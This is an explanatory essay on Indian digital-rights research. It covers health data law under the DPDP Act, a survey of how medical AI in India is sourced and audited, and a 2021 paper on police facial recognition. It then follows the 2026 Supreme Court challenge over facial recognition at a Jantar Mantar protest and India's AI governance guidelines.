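The 2018, 2019 and 2021 drafts of India's data protection law classed health data as sensitive personal data. Anyone who processed it would have needed explicit consent and had extra duties. In February 2022, Mohandas and Bedi argued in Medianama, a technology policy news site, that the 2021 draft was still unclear whether a Health ID itself counted as health data. If it didn't count, the number that links a person's records could have had less protection than the records themselves.

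The next draft removed the whole category, and the DPDP Act does not restore it. Mohandas (2024), in *Privacy, Policy and Preparedness and the Road Towards India's Digital Health Ecosystem*, explains that the sensitivity of data now matters mainly when the government decides which organisations to designate as significant data fiduciaries. Without such a designation, an HIV clinic has broadly the same duties under the Act as a shop that keeps a customer list.

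DISHA might have filled this gap. Mohandas cites reports that the government merged it into the general data protection law to avoid duplicating work. The general law then lost its special provisions for health data, so patients got neither those provisions nor DISHA. She suggests a separate health data statute, which the DPDP Act would allow.

The Act partly addresses Bedi's complaint that government health programmes operated without a data protection law, though most of the duties it imposes do not apply yet. It does not give the ABDM its own statute, and in late 2024 Sengupta and colleagues still described the NHA's data policies as lacking legislative backing.

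### The data behind medical AI

The health ministry has acknowledged that digital health records could also be used to train AI. Sengupta and colleagues studied where developers and hospitals in India get their data and how they check the systems built with it. Sengupta and Mohandas led the work. Bedi supported the research and was one of three reviewers.

The researchers divide the data supply chain into four stages: data sourcing, data processing, model development and deployment. For a tool that detects breast cancer, a developer first collects scans from hospitals or public datasets. Staff then remove the patients' names, mark the tumours and correct errors. An executive at a cancer startup told the researchers that some images of the right breast came labelled as the left. If nobody catches such an error during processing, it can affect a diagnosis. Next, the developer trains a model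 on the scans and tests it. Finally, a hospital buys the tool and fits it into its doctors' work.

A data collection agency surveyed 500 people online between January and April 2024: 150 medical professionals, 175 people from healthcare institutions and 175 from technology companies. The CIS team also interviewed 18 people, including doctors, developers, academics and policymakers.

About half of the respondents used a fairly even mix of open and proprietary data. Around 44% of the medical professionals and healthcare institutions used open data from places such as the United States and Europe. Interviewees attributed this to a shortage of digitised Indian records, and one academic warned that models trained on data from foreign patients might check for the wrong signs in Indian patients.

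About half of the medical professionals and technology companies said they used public sources "such as" TensorFlow, Google Images, SSRN and Google Scholar. The study also treats this as a sign of dependence on data from rich countries, but it is weaker evidence. TensorFlow is mainly a software library, SSRN is a collection of research papers and Google Scholar is a search engine, so the answer shows little about whose medical data trained a model.

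Only 26% of technology company respondents worked with doctors on AI, while 78% worked with other technology companies. Among healthcare institutions, 74% obtained AI systems from outside vendors and only 11% had in-house ones. Many healthcare institutions therefore depend on tools whose makers have had little contact with doctors.

### What an audit would check

An AI audit is a structured check of a system's data, performance and effects against stated criteria. Sengupta and colleagues describe one method, the Medical Algorithmic Audit, which could be applied to the breast cancer tool. The auditors would define what the tool is for, map how doctors use it and rank what could go wrong. They would collect the model, if it is available, and descriptions of its training data. Then they would study the model's errors, check whether it performs worse for some groups of patients and try to make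 it fail. Afterwards, the developer might change the model, the hospital might require a doctor to review certain results, and the auditors would plan a repeat audit.

Few organisations in the study seem to do anything so thorough. Only 7% of technology company respondents reported regular security audits and vulnerability assessments. When the researchers asked what mattered most in "reviews, evaluations, and audits", between 64% and 77% of each group chose privacy and security. Between 32% and 55% chose data sourcing, although much of the bias could enter there. The researchers combined the three terms because people often use them interchangeably, so the survey cannot show how many organisations have carried out an actual AI audit.

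The percentages also do not represent Indian healthcare as a whole. The agency selected people who already knew about medical AI, and 74% of the medical professionals practised in private facilities. Respondents may have described their employers too favourably, since almost none said that their organisation failed to verify its data sources. The team could not find patient groups working on AI or digital health, so the study provides little evidence of what patients think about the use of their records.

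Sengupta and colleagues recommend common audit standards, which the state, the medical profession or an independent board could develop. The Indian Council of Medical Research already encourages audits in its 2023 guidelines on medical AI, but the guidelines are voluntary and do not prescribe a method. The study also recommends amending existing laws to cover AI, training auditors in medicine as well as technology, and giving hospitals enough staff to record data accurately.

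The authors do not choose between internal and external audits. A company's own auditors can see the whole system but may face pressure from their employer, while outside auditors are more independent but may not get access to the model or its data. The authors want companies that audit themselves to publish the results, to prevent "audit-washing", in which a superficial check makes a product look safe. They also worry that full audits would be too much work for hospitals that can barely afford the AI.

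Their most practical proposal is probably to put feedback and regular assessments into contracts between hospitals and technology companies. Hospitals could ask for this now, without waiting for a law or national standard. A large hospital chain could perhaps insist on it, but a small clinic would have much less bargaining power.

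## Facial recognition, AI rules and the Global South

In *Facial Recognition Technology in India* (2021), Elonnai Hickok, Bedi, Aman Nair and Amber Sinha asked which law allowed the facial recognition that Indian police forces, airports and schools were already using. CIS published the paper jointly with a human rights and technology project at the University of Essex.

### How a face search works and fails

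Facial recognition software measures features of a face, such as the nose, the lips and the distance between eyes and chin, and turns the measurements into a set of numbers called a template. It then compares this template with others and scores how likely each pair is to show the same person. At an airport gate, it may only need to compare a traveller with one stored picture to verify her identity. To identify a stranger in a video, police have to search a whole database, and each extra picture adds another chance of a wrong match.

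Poor light, a bad angle, makeup or a changed expression can make facial recognition less accurate. The police must also choose the minimum score that counts as a match. A lower threshold helps them find more wanted people but also leads them to stop more people by mistake. Suppose a system wrongly flags one person in 1,000, and 50,000 people attend a rally, ten of them wanted by the police. It will flag about 50 people who are not wanted, so most of the alerts will be wrong even if it finds all ten.

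Hickok and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's facial recognition software on photos of members of the US Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 of them with photos of people who had been arrested, and the errors disproportionately affected people of colour. Hickok and colleagues fear that skin colour, region, religion and caste could affect results in India. They cite no accuracy test on Indian faces and ask for research on the subject.

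Their figures on Indian prisons may be more telling. Muslims, Dalits (the Scheduled Castes) and the Scheduled Tribes made up about 39% of the population but 55% of prisoners awaiting trial in 2015. A facial recognition search can only name people whose pictures are in the police database. Software that was equally accurate for everyone would therefore still produce more false matches for groups that the police arrest more often.

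### Who was using it

Hickok and colleagues collected examples from news reports, tenders and official documents. They found no common standards and little public information about how agencies gathered or stored the pictures.

| Place or body | What the system did |
|---|---|
| Airports (Digi Yatra) | Let passengers use their face as a boarding pass; voluntary, with deletion within an hour of departure |
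| Central school board | Checked students' faces before giving them digital documents |
| Punjab | Let officers photograph a suspect and search pictures of convicted offenders |
| Chennai | Compared CCTV footage with the state's criminal database and alerted police |
| Surat | Looked for people with a history of offences such as pickpocketing |
| Mirzapur, Uttar Pradesh | Let police, hotels, employers and the public check a face against a criminal database |

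The Mirzapur app is perhaps the most worrying of these, because someone could lose a job over a false match that no police officer had looked at.

Parliament had hardly discussed any of this, and by July 2021 members had asked only one question about the planned national police system. In February 2021 a home affairs minister told the lower house that policing was a matter for the states and that the central government kept no data on such systems. A year earlier, the upper house had heard that the central government's crime bureau had approval to build one.

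### The national police database and the Puttaswamy test

In July 2019 the National Crime Records Bureau invited bids for a National Automated Facial Recognition System (AFRS) that police across India could search. The system would have room for 10 million pictures at first and 50 million later, taken from police files, passport and visa records and other databases. It would also match faces in CCTV footage. In June 2020 the bureau withdrew the tender and issued a new one, which ruled out integration with CCTV systems, added images and videos from crime scenes, and no longer listed the databases that would supply the pictures.

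Hickok and colleagues used the AFRS as their main example when they applied the Puttaswamy test, which requires a law, a legitimate aim and proportionality.

The bureau had already told the Internet Freedom Foundation, in reply to a legal notice, that the cabinet had approved such a system in 2009 and that it needed no further authority. The authors objected that a cabinet note is not an Act of Parliament. They also checked whether an older statute could authorise the system. The Information Technology Act lets officials intercept, monitor and decrypt information on computers, the Telegraph Act covers communications, and the code of criminal procedure lets police demand documents and other things for an investigation. The authors thought the Information Technology Act might let the state collect existing CCTV footage but could not justify a network of dedicated facial recognition cameras.

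The government has a better argument than the cabinet note, which is that state police acts already give officers the duty to prevent and investigate crime, and the software could be a tool for doing so, like an album of photographs. The authors mention this argument only briefly, but they point out that India's surveillance laws were written when the state watched particular suspects, and that searching a crowd is different.

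Their argument about the aim is weaker. The tender listed criminals, missing people and unidentified bodies, while the bureau told the Internet Freedom Foundation that the main use would be to identify unknown people and the dead. They concluded that without a law setting out the grounds for use, it was hard to tell whether the aim was legitimate. Each of these aims is plainly legitimate. The long and shifting list is a problem mostly because it makes proportionality hard to judge.

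The tender gave the authors more evidence on proportionality, because it did not limit how long police could keep a picture, how serious an offence had to be before they ran a search, or where the pictures could come from. The authors compared this with the Supreme Court's Aadhaar judgment, which struck down compulsory linking of bank accounts to Aadhaar for treating every resident as a suspect. They wrote that using facial recognition on large parts of the population "may be regarded as disproportionate". A narrower system, such as one limited to serious crimes, might have worked as well for many investigations, and nothing in the tender suggests the bureau considered one.

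The test gives a slightly different result for a deployment that had already taken place. At a rally held by the Prime Minister in December 2019, Delhi Police filmed people at the metal detector gates and compared their faces with stored pictures. Protecting the Prime Minister is clearly a legitimate aim, but there was still no specific law. Proportionality depends on whose pictures police used, because a search for terror suspects is much easier to defend than a search for "miscreants". According to the newspaper report cited in the paper, police had about 2,000 images of terror suspects, 150,000 of "history sheeters" and a further group of "miscreants", a term nobody had formally defined.

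### Missing children

That report used a surprisingly broad definition of "history sheeters", which included accused people and prisoners as well as missing people and unidentified children found by the police. The strongest case for facial recognition in India concerns these children.

The Delhi High Court ordered the police to use facial recognition to trace missing children, and in April 2018 newspapers reported that a trial had correctly identified about 3,000. According to a later report, the system had matched 10,617 children with missing-person cases, and officials had verified the identities of 3,202 of them, or about 30%. Nobody had confirmed or ruled out the rest. Even the verified cases are a large benefit that would be difficult to achieve by having officers compare photographs by hand.

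Hickok and colleagues accepted that the technology can help to identify people and did not ask the police to stop using it. They wanted limits on what each database is for and which other databases it can connect to. For example, they asked whether police would compare a picture of a possible missing person only with the missing-persons section of the AFRS or with everything in it. A short statute could authorise the search for missing children and nothing else, so the success of that search is a weak argument for scanning rallies.

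### Other countries and the authors' proposals

The paper's most useful foreign comparison is a British case about South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in public. The High Court upheld this use in 2019, partly because the police had published their procedures and told the public when and where they were using the cameras. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in August 2020, finding that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Britain had a data protection statute and a code of practice at the time, and India had neither for this technology. An Indian court that followed the same reasoning would probably find a general duty to prevent crime too vague a legal basis for facial recognition.

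Elsewhere, rules on facial recognition varied. Hamburg's data protection commissioner found that police had broken data protection law by using it at the 2017 G20 summit, while Sweden's regulator let police use it because it worked better than identification by hand. Several American cities had banned it. The European Union was still considering a ban in public spaces when the paper came out, and its AI Act has since restricted live use by police.

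The authors proposed a legal framework for India rather than a ban. They listed thirteen safeguards for it, including independent oversight, impact assessments before use, limits on storage, and a right to see one's own records. They also asked for a common standard for the score that counts as a match, and for clear rules on how much weight a match carries as evidence. These two measures would directly reduce the harm from false matches. The proposals on consent and opting out suit airports better than police work, since suspects will not agree to a search. The authors allowed for exceptions to opting out but did not specify them.

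They also wanted to keep the PDP Bill's requirement that major users of biometric data assess the risks first, though they recognised that the government could exempt the police from it. The DPDP Act still lets the government exempt state bodies.

### The protest at Jantar Mantar

Five years later, the Supreme Court has to consider many of the same questions. On 20 July 2026, the Cockroach Janta Party led a protest at Jantar Mantar in Delhi over a leaked exam paper. A. A. Rahim, a member of the upper house for the Communist Party of India (Marxist), then challenged the police's use of facial recognition there. The Pioneer's *Plea in SC against Delhi Police's facial recognition usage* (2026) reports his claim that police monitored protesters, journalists and passers-by with CCTV cameras, drones and a mobile command vehicle, and linked the data to permanent criminal databases. Kava and Karunakaran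 also mention smart glasses and a separate case before the Delhi High Court in *Explained*.

Rahim wants the court to stop indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law on it. His petition relies on the three Puttaswamy conditions, as the 2021 paper did, though his lawyers may not have drawn on the paper. Parliament had since passed one relevant statute, the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022. According to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026), Rahim argues that the Act does not authorise biometric surveillance of people at civilian assemblies. He also says that Delhi Police confirmed, in reply to a right to information request, that they had made no privacy impact assessment. According to him, they had earlier described the technology as a way to trace missing people and identify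 the dead. If he is right, the use of facial recognition has spread as Hickok, Bedi and their co-authors feared.

The police replied that they had used the system only to find people with criminal records. Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that the police counted 2,873 such people between 20 and 26 July. Their reply answers part of the complaint, because a system that names only people with records leaves most protesters anonymous. But the system has to scan everyone's face to find people with records, and someone with an old conviction has the same right to protest as anyone else. The figure of 2,873 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many matches were wrong and what counted as a criminal record.

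The court agreed on 13 August to hear Rahim's petition with earlier ones on the issue. On 3 November it asked for a response to a plea against facial surveillance at designated protest sites. Jain (2026) reports in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?* that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked what privacy a person can reasonably expect in public.

The 2021 paper discusses one possible answer, the "mosaic theory", which American judges took up in *United States v. Jones*. A passer-by who sees a woman at a protest learns little about her, but a system that recognises her there, at a clinic and at a mosque can reveal her politics, health and religion, even though each place was open to public view. One of the Puttaswamy judges made a similar point about combining separate stores of information, but by 2021 no Indian court had applied the theory to state surveillance. In the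 Aadhaar case, the Supreme Court avoided it by accepting the government's assurance that the data stayed in separate databases. Courts may find it harder to avoid the theory with facial recognition if police did link protesters' faces to criminal records.

Delhi Police have not waited for the ruling to plan facial recognition systems. In *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions*, McConvey (2026) reported in October that they were planning riot vans equipped with AI and a network of facial recognition cameras.

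### General rules for AI

India has no dedicated law on facial recognition, and the government has chosen not to write a general one on AI. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up an AI subcommittee in November 2023, which published its report on 6 January 2025. The report proposed a central body to coordinate ministries and regulators, with a technical secretariat inside the ministry. The secretariat would keep a database of AI incidents and encourage companies to make voluntary commitments on transparency. The subcommittee advised against giving these bodies statutory powers yet, because that would first require careful study of gaps, needs and unintended effects. The ministry's top civil servant said the same month that existing law was sufficient for now and that he was in no hurry to regulate AI.

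In November 2025 the government published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which take much the same approach. They rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, on the grounds that these laws already cover many of the risks and a new law could hold back innovation. This is sensible for fraud committed with AI, for example, since fraud is already a crime. It helps the protesters at Jantar Mantar less, because the dispute there is over whether any existing law lets the police scan their faces, and a company's voluntary promises do not bind the police.

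CIS had commented on the subcommittee's report in March 2025, in a response by Mohandas, Sengupta and Anubha Sinha. Bedi did not write it, so it is not evidence of her views, though it has much in common with work she signed.

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) welcomed the report but objected that an incident database records harm only after it has happened. It recommended assessing risks before deployment. The subcommittee had particularly emphasised reports from public bodies, which often buy AI systems from others and may not know how they work. CIS wanted researchers and civil society groups to have access to the database as well. It also feared that experts on loan from companies could capture the secretariat, and suggested a cap on their share of the seats and full disclosure of their affiliations.

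The subcommittee had favoured "techno-legal" measures, which use technology to enforce rules. In response, CIS cited a blockchain land registry in Andhra Pradesh that had some success but weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. It wanted the government to map existing laws and check whether regulators could handle AI before using such tools. It also argued that audits should accompany voluntary transparency, citing figures on privacy and security reviews from its own healthcare survey, though those figures do not show how common proper audits are.

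On copyright, CIS was closer to the developers' position. The subcommittee had read Indian law as allowing very little use of protected works without permission. CIS said it was premature to presume that training a model on such works infringes copyright, and suggested exceptions to help India build its own models.

### What Bedi and her colleagues asked of the United Nations forum

Bedi did sign a short text on AI governance a month earlier. On 14 February, Sengupta, Paul and Bedi (2025) answered the Internet Governance Forum's call for suggestions for its 2025 programme with *Submission to IGF 2025 Call for Thematic Inputs*. They complained that people had come to accept AI as inevitable and now mostly discussed how to use it for good. They wanted the forum also to discuss where nobody should use AI because the harm outweighs the benefit, where AI should use fewer resources, and how to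 put such limits into practice.

This goes further than the 2021 paper, which asked for rules on facial recognition but not for a ban on any use. But the submission doesn't name any use that should be banned, so a government could agree with all of it and continue scanning crowds.

Sengupta, Paul and Bedi returned to a problem from the CIS healthcare study, the use of data from rich countries to train diagnostic tools used in the Global South (the poorer countries, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America). They asked for regional discussions of where training data comes from, whether developers obtained it ethically and whether it suits the place where they use it, above all in healthcare and finance. They also raised the use of children's data to build generative AI, mostly without the children's knowledge or consent. For digital identity systems, they called for legislation, as Bedi had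 in her work on the Health ID, and added a call for oversight by lawmakers and courts.

On representation, they asked for "robust support" for civil society groups at the forum and in similar processes, especially those from the Global South, and for less duplication between United Nations bodies. A small organisation can't send people to every meeting, so overlapping processes favour governments and large companies. They also wanted fewer topics and at least ten minutes for questions in every session.

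A year later, in February 2026, India hosted the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits to take place in the Global South. It ended with a non-binding declaration. Hosting gave a Global South government more influence over the agenda, which met part of the concern about representation. But Sengupta, Paul and Bedi had asked for support for independent groups that might disagree with their governments. CIS was by then in a poor position to take part, because it had lost its licence to receive foreign money two months after the submission.
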